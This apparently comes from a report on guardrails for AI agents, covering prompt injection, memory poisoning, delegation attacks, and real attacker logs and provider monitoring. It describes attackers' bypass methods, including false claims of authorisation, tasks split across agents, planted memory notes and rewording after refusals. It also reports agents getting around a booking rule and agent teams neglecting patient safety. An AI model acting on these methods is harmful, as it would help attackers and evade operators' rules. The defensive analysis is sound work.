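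Anthropic's published comparison with other companies' models covers prompt injection but does not directly test misuse by users. It used 1,130 attacks from a public competition, covering coding, computer use and other tools. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for Google because the competition had used Gemini 3.1 Pro to find the attacks.

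### Browser and computer-use agents

A user who jailbreaks a browser agent may want it to break into an account, post abuse or collect information about a private person. A computer-use agent can do the same through any program on the screen. In most of these tasks the harm happens when the agent submits something, such as when it sends a threatening message.

A guardrail cannot always predict what a click will do. A tool call such as `delete_files(server)` names the action and its target, but a click identifies only a place on the page, and the website's software determines what happens next. A button marked "Continue" might open another form or charge a saved card, depending on how the site works and what the user entered several pages earlier, and the current screen may not show either. Agents also sometimes click the wrong thing, so a guardrail that relies on the agent's stated plan can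 approve one action while the agent performs another.

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for training guards to predict these effects. (This is a different team from the one behind StepGuard.) Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each website looking for actions that change something, and gave each action one of three risk levels. Three reviewers then checked the labels. The dataset has 4,939 actions from 193 websites.

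| Risk level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Changes nothing that lasts | Following a link, typing a review without submitting it |
| Low | Has minor, reversible effects on the user alone | Logging out, adding an item to a cart |
| High | Has serious or irreversible effects, or affects other people | Sending an email, deleting an account, booking a test drive |

Even the annotators could not always tell from the page how to label an action. When they were unsure, the labelling tool let them carry out the action and then correct the label.

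The guard's task is to compute

*y* = *f*(*S*, *A*, *R*),

where *S* is the state of the page, *A* is the proposed action, *R* is the written definition of the risk levels and *y* is the predicted level. The page can reach the guard as a screenshot with a box around the target, or as text that lists the buttons and fields.

Leading general models of the time, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the correct risk level for fewer than 60% of actions. Their recall for high-risk actions, the share they labelled as high-risk, was also below 60%. Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that can read screenshots. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and its high-risk recall from 20% to 76%. (The paper's introduction puts the final recall at over 80%.) A version less than half the size reached 76% accuracy, so a useful guard can run on little compute. Today's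 leading models may well do better without special training.

With a recall of 76%, the guard still misses about one in four high-risk actions. If a task includes three such actions and the errors are independent, the guard catches all three only 44% of the time. It does worse on types of websites it wasn't trained on, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that it is not reliable enough for high-stakes use.

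An operator can catch more by also pausing the agent at low-risk actions, but low-risk and high-risk actions together make up about two thirds of the dataset. The share in normal browsing is surely smaller, because the annotators were looking for such actions. Still, a user who has to approve every item added to a cart will soon stop reading the prompts.

WebGuard is also designed for honest users whose agents might make a mistake. When the guard flags an action, the agent pauses and asks the user, and a malicious user will approve it. The risk levels measure an action's effect, not its purpose. Booking a test drive is therefore rated high-risk, although it is usually innocent. If a user opens fifty pages about a former partner, which may be stalking, each action is rated safe. Against misuse, a guard like this is probably most useful for choosing which steps a slower guard, or a person other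 than the user, should examine.

That makes it more important for the model to refuse the whole task. Anthropic tests this with 112 malicious tasks for computer-use agents, covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. The agents control a sandboxed computer through the screen and typed commands, again without the classifiers Anthropic adds in its products.

| Model | Malicious computer-use tasks refused |
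|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.7% |

Mythos 5.1 went along with about 16 of the 112 tasks, and Opus 5 with about seven. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 mainly by refusing to compile information about private individuals or produce fraudulent documents. The models ranked differently in the coding test, where Opus 5 had no such lead, so a model that refuses well in one workflow won't necessarily do so in another. Anthropic reports no matching set of harmless tasks here, so some of Opus 5's advantage could come from a general reluctance that would also affect honest users.

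Some abuse is visible only across many posts or accounts. Anthropic also tests whether an agent can run a campaign to discourage people from voting, on simulated social networks that ban accounts and limit posting. It uses versions of its models with reduced safety training, which roughly approximate what an attacker would have after a complete jailbreak. Mythos 5.1 scored a median of 29.5 out of 32 points, compared with 23.5 for Opus 5. Scores that close to the maximum may reflect the limits of the test more than the model's ability, and no real people took part. Still, a guard that checks one post at a time would have trouble detecting such a campaign, since many of the posts could pass for ordinary opinions, so the provider or the social network has to connect the accounts.

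An operator can reduce the uncertainty about clicks by having the agent make fewer of them. If a website has an API, the agent can call a named function such as `book_room(hotel, date, price)`, and fixed rules can check each argument. Otherwise, the operator can give the agent a separate browser profile without saved cards or logins that the task doesn't need, so a mistaken click on "Continue" can't charge those cards.

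### Customer-service agents

A customer who attacks a customer-service agent usually wants money or information, such as a refund outside the rules or another customer's address. Customer service is the easiest of the three workflows to protect with fixed rules because the agents have only a few tools, the company controls all of them, and an attack normally does its harm in a single tool call.

Suppose an online shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery. It could write that rule in the agent's prompt and provide a tool called `refund(order, amount, reason)`. An attacker then has to persuade the model only once. The safer design leaves the model nothing to decide except which order the customer means. In the notation of the IT-support policy, where LOGIN is the account that the person signed in with, the rule could be:

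```
ALLOW refund(order)   if order belongs to LOGIN
                      and delivery record is under 31 days old
                      and order has no earlier refund
                      amount: price paid
                      pay to: card used for the order
BLOCK everything else
```

A customer whose parcel came in the spring may convince the model that it arrived last week, but the software will refuse the refund when it checks the courier's record. Limits enforced in software also prevent most disclosures of other customers' data, if the address lookup function returns only the signed-in customer's address.

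The rule fails if an attacker can impersonate the customer. Some services identify customers by asking for a name and an order number in the chat, and an attacker may know both. A one-time code sent to the phone number on file would be a stronger check.

Software cannot check other facts against a record, so attackers will prefer claims that depend on them. If the shop also gives refunds for damaged goods, somebody has to decide whether the vase arrived broken. The company can let the agent approve small claims, cap the total per customer and send larger claims to staff.

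*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash et al., 2025) introduces CRAFT, an automated attacker that looks for openings in a service agent's policy. CRAFT uses several cooperating agents to attack airline and retail service agents. It extracts the parts of the company's policy relevant to its goal, reasons about them and plans an approach before the conversation starts, then uses the policy to guide what it says to the agent. For example, someone who wants to cancel a ticket that only certain passengers may cancel would learn from the policy which circumstances to claim.

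Nakash and colleagues conclude that to test these agents effectively, a tester has to know the policy and plan ahead, as well as word requests persuasively. So a company that tries only stock jailbreak prompts on its service agent will probably overestimate the agent's safety. Keeping the policy secret offers little protection, because customers need to know most of it. Tests that draw on the policy are better used to find the conditions that the agent accepts on the customer's word, so that the company can have them checked against its records.

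Rules can also fail without an attacker. In one airline test, an agent was supposed to refuse any change to a basic economy booking. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights, which the rules allowed for the better cabin. The test scored this as a failure, but Anthropic described it as an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution, as quoted in *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025).

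Code would not have prevented this if the programmer had simply translated the written rule:

```
FORBID change_flight(booking)  if current fare = basic economy
```

After the upgrade, the current fare is no longer basic economy and the change goes through. A rule based on the purchase record closes the gap:

```
FORBID change_flight(booking)  if original fare = basic economy
```

The airline first has to decide whether it wants to sell the upgrade. If it does, the first rule is correct and the test was wrong.

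Clearer wording can also work on a cooperative model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the behaviour disappeared when the policy said it aimed to prevent any route to a change, not just a direct one. This fix is easy and worth making, but nobody in that test was trying to talk the model out of the policy, so the result is no evidence that the wording would withstand an attack. The company also needs code to enforce any rule that matters.

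Checks on tool calls do not cover what the agent writes to the customer. An agent that cannot issue a refund can still promise one, and the company may then have to honour the promise or deal with an angry customer. An output filter can compare any refund or discount mentioned in a reply with the tool calls that succeeded. This task is much narrower than judging whether a text is harmful, so it should produce fewer false positives. Fixed rules will still block honest customers whose good reasons are not recorded in any database, so these customers need a way to reach a person.

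| | Coding agent | Browser or computer-use agent | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker usually wants | Malware, or help with a break-in | Surveillance, fraud or abuse, often on a large scale | A forbidden refund, or someone else's data |
| Step that does the harm | Writing the program, or running a command against a target | Submitting a form or message, or collecting many pages about one person | One payment, booking change or disclosure |
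| Guardrail best placed to see it | The model and the provider's classifiers, if they can read the whole project | The model for the task as a whole, a guard for each submission, and monitoring across accounts | A rule in code that reads the company's own records |
| Evidence that it works | Recent Claude models refused 84–92% of malicious requests | Recent Claude models refused 82–94% of malicious tasks, and a trained guard recognised about 76% of high-risk actions | The customer's wording cannot change the result of a record lookup, but published attack tests target the model's judgement and not such rules |
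| Main weakness | Attackers and defenders make the same requests | The screen may not reveal what a click will do | Some claims have no record, and a rule may not match what the company intended |

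## How do guardrails work when agents keep memories or delegate to other agents?

Most guardrails check one run of one agent, but memory and delegation move some of the evidence of an attack outside that run. An agent with memory can act on text that an attacker planted a month earlier, and an agent that delegates may give each helper only part of the task.

### What changes when an agent remembers

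An agent's memory is usually a store of notes and past cases outside the model. When a request comes in, the harness searches the store for the entries most similar to the request and adds a few to the prompt. The IT-support agent created such an entry when it noted that the reporting server fills up every few months.

Suppose jmarsh persuades the agent in March to save a note that finance staff may receive administrator lists without an audit. The agent sends no list in March. In May she asks for one in one plain sentence, the harness retrieves the note, and the model treats it as company practice. A classifier that screens only the May ticket finds no sign of an attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that this kind of attack consists of a normal-looking write and a normal-looking read, and that no single session contains evidence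 of both.

The attack succeeds only if the entry gets into the store, the harness retrieves it, and the model acts on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured all three steps for prompt injection, using documents that led an assistant to save a false memory about its user. In later agent tasks related to that memory, all three steps succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 5% in unrelated tasks.

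Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest model to fool, mainly because it seldom saved false entries. When the models managed their own memories, it saved 6.5% of the entries meant to change an agent's actions, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.5. But Sonnet 4.6 was much less cautious about its own memory than about suspicious documents, and once such an entry was in its prompt, it acted on it in 60% of related tasks.

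### How a user can poison a shared memory

The attacker can also be an ordinary user. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presented MINJA, an attack on agents that reuse past cases as worked examples. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to record a false connection, for example that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. When someone else later asks about the first patient, the harness retrieves those records and the agent looks up the wrong patient.

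On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the intended record, and the agent then gave the redirected answer to 76.8% of the victim's questions. The share of redirected answers ranged from 57% to 99% across agents and datasets.

The main tests used agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, under conditions that favoured the attacker. All users shared one memory, which started with four records or none. The harmless queries never mentioned the victim's patient number or product, so the attacker's records had little competition for retrieval. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one medical database. The rate stayed above 80% on another medical database and in a web shop.

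*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the MINJA attack with six genuine records already in the agent's memory, two of them about the victim. The success rate fell from 62% to 7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to 0% with Llama 3.1 8B. It rose again to 38% and 27%, respectively, when the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three and the attack used more queries. The paper tested only one pair of patients, but both studies suggest that MINJA works best when the memory is new or contains few records.

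A redirected lookup can harm a patient, but it is a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety rule. Mia and colleagues list MINJA among jailbreak attacks but describe the evidence on jailbreaks through memory as limited. The 76.8% figure measures how far one user can influence another's session, not how often a planted memory would get an agent to do something it normally refuses.

### Checking what goes into memory

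The earliest point to stop a bad memory entry is before the harness saves it. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen the attack queries. With a prompt written for this attack, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 on one medical database but none of 135 in a web shop. With a general prompt, it caught 53 of 135 in the shop but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the medical database.

Scoring each memory entry for trustworthiness did no better. In tests by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, a scorer built on GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidate entries, leaving the memory empty. A scorer built on Gemini 2.0 Flash admitted 82 of 151 entries, all with perfect scores, but 54 of those 82 were malicious.

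These are old models, and some newer ones do much better. Pulipaka and colleagues used automated search to write an instruction telling models not to save memories just because a document asks them to. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none of the planted entries, even under an adaptive attack. The instruction cut Kimi K2.6's rate of saving false preferences and beliefs from 95% to 6%, but an adaptive attack raised the rate to 65%.

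A company with a narrow workflow can rely less on such judgments by restricting what a memory may contain. The IT-support agent needs to remember faults and fixes, so the harness could limit each memory to a date and a server, fault and fix chosen from lists. The memory would then have no field for a note about who may receive administrator lists.

### Recording where a memory came from

An attacker who controls the wording of an entry can make it sound reliable. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, found that a model rated confidently worded false claims at 0.96 for reliability and hedged ones at 0.25. Singh therefore limits the rating by source:

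*r* = min(*p*, *c*),

where *p* is the trust assigned to the source and *c* is the confidence of the wording. Confident wording can never raise *r* above *p*.

When two claims compete, each report multiplies the odds of its own claim by *r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the rating of its source. Four true reports from sources rated 0.9 put the odds of the truth at 9⁴, or about 6,600 to 1. Fifty false reports from sources rated 0.5 leave those odds unchanged, but at 0.55 they multiply the odds of the false claim by about 23,000, which outweighs the four true reports. This is consistent with Singh's simulations, in which the defence withstood any number of false reports from sources rated 0.5 or less and failed above about 0.55. Fifty false reports from sources rated 0.2 never succeeded against it, but always succeeded against simpler memories.

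The same arithmetic penalises honest corrections, because it treats a true report from a source rated 0.3 as evidence against what the report says. When Singh sent honest corrections through a source with that rating, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. The defence also failed completely when a trusted tool repeated the false claim, unless the system traced the claim back to its origin. Singh assigned the trust ratings by hand and did not build the tracing.

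*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) gives each memory entry a digital signature from its writer and links to the earlier entries that influenced it. If strong links lead back to an outside source, the agent may still read the entry, but the harness blocks any sensitive action based on it. In scripted tests, signatures alone stopped one of three types of attack, while signatures with links stopped all three. Signatures alone fail when the agent summarises poisoned material, because the summary carries the agent's own valid signature.

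The links are estimates, and they can weaken along a chain. If the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each summary, the fifth link has a strength of only 0.22. A system that ignores links below 0.3 would stop tracing the influence there. An attacker might try to create long chains for this reason, but Ouyang and Hou did not test attacks that adapt to the defence.

To defend against a malicious user, the record also has to include the user's login. The harness could then use an entry only in that user's sessions until someone approves it for everyone. This would prevent MINJA from affecting other users unless the attacker stole an account, but jmarsh would still be able to retrieve her own note in May.

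### Expiry and checks on retrieval

Deleting memory entries after a set time limits how long a bad entry can do harm, but it also removes useful knowledge. A 30-day limit would erase the note about a disk that fills up every few months. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant a record just before the victim arrives. There is little evidence on how well expiry works. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues lowered the trust in entries as they aged, but the malicious ones had started with perfect trust scores and all would have passed the check at retrieval.

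The last chance to stop a malicious entry is when the harness retrieves it. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses as a baseline an auditor model that removes manipulative entries before the agent reads them. A-MemGuard compares the reasoning that each retrieved memory leads to and treats outliers as suspect. The *Systematic Survey* reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%. But an attacker can fill the store with consistent false entries until the genuine ones are the outliers, and *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails against this attack.

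In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) found much weaker protection against a wider range of attacks. They counted only questions that the agent answered properly both without memory and with clean memory. Poisoning the memory changed an average of 58.8% of those answers for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and five defences lowered that figure by 0 to 8.2 percentage points. A-MemGuard lowered it most, but its improvement came almost entirely against one kind of attack, which changes the order in which the agent learns from its experiences.

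Many of these attacks contain no false record for a filter to find. Suppose the IT-support agent restarts a test server ten times without asking, and every restart goes well. The records are all genuine, but a memory that condenses them to "restart servers without asking" is dangerous if the agent applies it to the payroll server. In tests of this kind, DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved properly on 99.4% of questions within the original setting and 26.7% outside it. Pan and colleagues measured susceptibility under controlled conditions, so the figures do not estimate the risk to a deployed system.

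Because these defences are so uneven, a company should not let an agent treat a memory as permission. The audit-register lookup would still block jmarsh in May, whatever note she planted in the agent's memory in March.

### What delegation changes

In many multi-agent systems, an orchestrator plans the task, gives parts of it to worker agents and combines their results. Each worker may receive only its own part. If jmarsh jailbreaks an orchestrator to get a colleague's private files, the orchestrator can divide the theft among three workers, the last of which sends the archive. She no longer has to split the task into separate tickets herself. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), who showed that attackers can combine individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that none of the models reliably completes alone.

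A worker agent may also treat another agent's message as authorised. The orchestrator's instructions often arrive where a user's request normally goes in the prompt, so a model that ranks instructions by source gives them a user's authority. Ouyang and Hou treat messages from agents on computers outside the company's control as external material, like web pages. This rule doesn't help when jmarsh has jailbroken the company's own purchasing agent and the message comes from that agent.

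The harness can deal with this by attaching the original person's login to every delegated request. The worker's permissions for that request are then

*R*(request) = *R*(person) ∩ *R*(worker),

the actions that both the person and the worker may take. In the IT-support policy, LOGIN would be jmarsh even when the ticket came from the purchasing agent. If the software recorded the purchasing agent's own account instead, she could borrow any rights that account has.

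Unsafe instructions can also spread from one agent to others. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations of jailbreaks spreading through shared memory and of malicious instructions spreading between agents in ordinary messages. Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many agents each affected agent reaches and how often the instruction works. If each affected agent messages five others and the instruction works on 30% of them, each one affects 1.5 more on average, and the outbreak grows. A filter that catches half of these messages lowers the average to 0.75, and the outbreak ends after affecting about four agents in total. A mediocre filter can therefore stop an outbreak, even though it would protect any single agent poorly. Shared memory makes containment harder because one entry can reach every agent that uses the store.

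### Where to put the guardrail

Xu and colleagues describe research on the risks of multi-agent systems as largely exploratory, so the comparison below is based on what each guardrail can read, not on measured results.

| Position | What the guardrail can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request, the whole plan and the results that workers return | Material that workers read and actions that they do not report |
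| Each worker | One subtask, the material the worker reads and each tool call | The purpose of the whole task |
| Messages between agents | Who asks whom for what, and instructions that keep reappearing | Tool calls, private memories and splits in which every message looks harmless |

A guardrail at the orchestrator is in the best position to recognise a split task, but it must run outside the orchestrator's model, or the jailbreak that corrupts the plan may corrupt the check too. A guardrail at the worker can block the harmful call itself, and is much more useful if the harness also sends it the user's exact words rather than the orchestrator's paraphrase. In the theft of the private files, a guardrail at the third worker could then compare the outgoing archive with jmarsh's original request.

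Message checks fit between these two and are the natural place to stop an instruction from spreading. They should also apply to writes to shared memory, since agents can communicate through it without sending a message.

All three positions assume that one company runs the whole system. If an attacker runs the orchestrator privately and rents worker agents from several providers, each provider sees only a fragment of the task. The task is then as hard to trace as one a person splits by hand across accounts.

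### Do agents in a team check each other?

A company might hope that a worker agent would notice a strange subtask and report it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested how safely teams of Claude models behave when nobody is attacking them, so their study isn't about jailbreaks as such.

In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending. Treating even the 27 sickest of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, and discharging the rest at $500 each, costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

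A single agent usually put more weight on safety than a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents. In a sepsis detection task, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with the team than with the single agent for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower for Opus 4.7, and about one point lower for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, which involved a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. You therefore can't predict much about how a team of a model's copies will behave from testing the model alone.

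Each programmer in the teams tended to stay within its own module. The teams ran the finished sepsis program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but the link was much weaker for the recommender.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat partly improved results on the sepsis task for two models. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better but unevenly. A safety specification written by the manager helped modestly and inconsistently. Combining the lead and the specification was the most reliable remedy on both software tasks. When teams wrote consulting proposals with Opus 4.1, adding an independent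 ethics lead was enough for them to outperform the single agent.

These results suggest defending against jailbreaks by giving one component clear responsibility for the whole task. But an agent that can change every file is also a valuable target. A safety lead that can only pause the work and alert a person would be safer, though Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that version.

### Defences made of several agents

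A guardrail can also be made up of several agents. *AegisLLM*, by Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, divides the work of answering a question among four roles. An orchestrator judges whether the question is safe, a responder answers it, and an evaluator checks the question and answer together. If either check fails, a deflector refuses or gives an uninformative reply. An automated procedure tunes each role's instructions on labelled examples, so the developer doesn't need to retrain a model.

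The system improved on the unprotected model by 51% on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks. On another test, it wrongly refused 7.9% of harmless requests, compared with 18% to 55% for similar defences. These are good results for a method that needs no retraining, but Cai and colleagues obtained them in 2025 on question answering with open models, so the results do not show whether the system would stop a harmful tool call.

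An ordinary question needs three model calls instead of one. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the orchestrator approves a question about how to visualise the stages of a cyberattack, but the evaluator rejects the answer. The question then goes back to the orchestrator and on to the deflector, which brings the total to five calls. A security team might well ask that question for a training course. If the system checked every step of an agent run with 200 model calls, the run would need at least 600. The cost might not triple, because the two checks can be short, but each step would have to wait for both.

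The four roles can all run on the same underlying model, so a disguised attack that gets past the orchestrator may also get past the evaluator. But unlike an agent in a group chat, the evaluator has a defined job and can send an answer back. A company could keep most of that benefit at a lower cost by using a different, smaller model as the evaluator and running it only for risky actions.

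## How are agents misused in practice, and how is misuse traced across sessions?

Most evidence about real attackers comes from logs they carelessly left behind and from the companies whose models they used. It shows individual attacks in detail but not how common misuse is.

In the recovered logs, attackers rarely used elaborate jailbreaks. They usually claimed to have permission or divided the work into parts that looked ordinary. Providers can therefore learn little from the wording of a single request, so they have begun to store traffic, compare sessions and check the identity of people who do security work.

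### What the attackers' own logs show

In August 2026, Talos, the threat intelligence group at the technology company Cisco, published an analysis of prompt logs from attackers who had used tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most often, the attacker claimed to own the target or to be taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty (a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws), and the model had no records to check these claims against. The analysis found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

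One operator with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test the protection on a home network. The model had already built the basic tool when it began to object, after large numbers of devices, apparently Android televisions, started to connect. The operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them.

Other attackers split up their tasks. Hephaestus, a toolkit that Talos examined, has more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written procedures, each covering one stage of an intrusion. No agent received the whole objective, and the instructions used neutral wording. Its operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model had resisted. A Russian-speaking fraudster instead saved a note in the model's memory that all targets were pre-approved, so that the claim would apply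 to every later session.

Models refused inconsistently. A Brazilian operator's agent declined to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. In other sessions, it started guessing passwords after the operator simply claimed to own the site. Talos had the complete logs and still could not determine whether this operator was a criminal or a legitimate consultant, so a classifier that reads one request has little chance of doing so.

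*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, a June 2026 post by the security research group OALABS (Open Analysis), follows a single attacker in more detail. He had put Claude Code and Codex on a server he had broken into, and the server's owner copied his files before removing him. The files included more than 1,000 agent sessions and evidence of breaches at at least 14 companies.

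The attacker presented his requests as part of an authorised security test and often gave only vague instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), Claude then researched exposed services, wrote the exploit code and collected the data. The logs don't show whether he made any money.

The logs recorded only ten policy violations, nine from Claude Opus 4.5 and one from GPT-5.2-Codex. The share of harmful requests that the models refused could be higher or lower than 1%, because a session can contain many harmful requests or none. Both models were also at least a generation old. Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to profit from the stolen data. As with the flooding tool, the purpose became obvious only after much of the harm was done. He got past most of the blocks by rewording his requests.

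### What the providers' reports add

A provider can detect attackers even if they leave no logs where others might find them. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and traced it to a group that it believes with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty targets worldwide, and succeeded in some cases.

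Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. The human operators had groups of Claude Code instances search for weaknesses, break in, move through the victims' networks and take data. The percentage is the share of work the attackers handed over and doesn't measure how well the agents did it.

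This way of working has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by spies, criminals and political activists that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and a person directed every step of some of the most serious break-ins.

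Each source leaves out a different part of the picture.

| Evidence | How it came to light | What it probably misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | Attackers accidentally exposed their logs | Careful attackers, and attackers who gave up after a refusal |
| OALABS | The owner of a hacked server copied the attacker's files | Everyone except one inexperienced attacker |
| Anthropic | The company's own monitoring, and tips from outsiders | Attacks that the monitoring missed, and attacks that used other companies' models |

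Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models. This may be partly because Talos found them by looking for the logs that cloud-based tools leave on a computer. Exposed servers are also a common source of evidence in other investigations. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes an exposed server that held over 13,000 files from an operation with more than 900 successful exploits.

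The evidence is biased towards careless attackers, so it is risky to conclude that elaborate jailbreaks are rare. Skilled attackers may use them and hide their traces. But an attacker has no reason to develop an elaborate jailbreak while simply claiming to have permission works.

Anthropic chose its cases for being notable rather than typical. It found no malicious cyber operations on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards than the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that the attackers used. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the stronger safeguards work, because attackers had much less opportunity to use Fable 5, which came out only in June 2026 and was then withdrawn for a time.

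### Why a filter on one session is not enough

With a toolkit like Hephaestus, each session may contain only a task that a security team would also assign, so a filter that reads one session has nothing to flag. Some attackers also store their progress between sessions. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group that saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions, so it could resume a campaign in a new session without explaining the campaign's purpose.

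Suppose an intrusion requires five kinds of request, and an ordinary user has an independent 10% chance of making each kind in a given month for innocent reasons. Among a million ordinary users, a rule that flags anyone who makes at least one such request will flag about 410,000 people that month, while a rule that requires all five will flag about 10.

The second figure is too optimistic, because the requests are not independent for people whose job involves all five. If the service also has 2,000 professional security testers, the stricter rule flags about 2,010 honest users. That is still far fewer than 410,000, but most of them are professionals, and the provider needs to know who they are because more analysis of their requests won't clear them.

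The stricter rule also fails if the attacker makes each request from a different account. Providers therefore have to link accounts as well as sessions, using whatever the accounts have in common. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news websites to one operator's account because the sites shared hosting and all appeared within ten weeks. In other propaganda operations, nearly identical instruction files appeared in hundreds of sessions, and comparing sessions can reveal this kind of repetition.

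Attackers try to hide the links between their sessions. Some propaganda groups used foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts and bought access through services that hid their internet addresses. Looser matching would catch more attackers, but it would also link more unrelated people who share an office network or a popular set of instructions.

### Storing traffic for later analysis

A provider can compare requests over time only if it keeps them. Since Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two examples of attacks that are visible only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, which retries a prompt in hundreds of slight variations. The other is an espionage or extortion campaign, which leaves a pattern across many separate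 tasks.

Keeping conversations for 30 days is a compromise. If an attacker spaces five steps two weeks apart, any 30-day period contains at most three of them. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for longer, but this helps only if one of the early steps looked suspicious enough to flag. The attackers in the published cases mostly worked much faster, and some break-ins took two or three hours.

The rule mainly affected businesses, because Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the research firm Forrester, says the rule overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept no data, and customers could opt out only by not using the models. A bank or law firm might be legally unable to accept that. Storing the prompts of many honest users to find a few attackers also creates a risk.

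Anthropic staff have no access to the stored data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records every access. These measures do more to prevent casual snooping than to help a customer who has a duty not to share the data at all.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement in September after businesses objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which lets a customer keep the data in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse a rolling window of traffic, but they send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them.

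This arrangement works well when the attacker is a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login, because the customer wants to catch them and knows what its staff should be doing. If the customer itself were the attacker, the warnings would go to the people who caused them. Anthropic reduces that risk by limiting the system to eligible organisations.

Until the new system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable with no data retention, so it can screen their requests as they arrive but cannot compare them later.

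### Suspending accounts and sharing intelligence

A provider that identifies an attacker can suspend the account, sometimes before outside investigators contact it. Hyrax (2026) summarises an investigation by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, into an attacker who had set up four AI coding tools. OpenAI's safeguards refused requests from an account that appeared to belong to him, and when the attempts continued, OpenAI disabled the account before Unit 42 had shared any information with the company. This did not end the campaign, because the attacker also had direct access to DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

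Providers often suspend an attacker's access only after the first victims have been attacked. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen API keys (the codes that let a program use a paid service). Software spread the activity over many keys so that it blended in with their legitimate owners' traffic. Another group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. Detection across sessions can shorten campaigns like these, but when a break-in takes two or three hours, a next-day review comes too late to protect the first victim.

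Suspending a stolen key also interrupts its owner's service, but the owner needs to replace the key anyway. A provider can look for sudden changes in how a customer's key is used, which are easier to spot if the customer normally runs a narrow workflow. If a customer-service company's key is suddenly used to scan foreign government networks, the change should be easy to notice, but the same activity might look normal on a security company's key.

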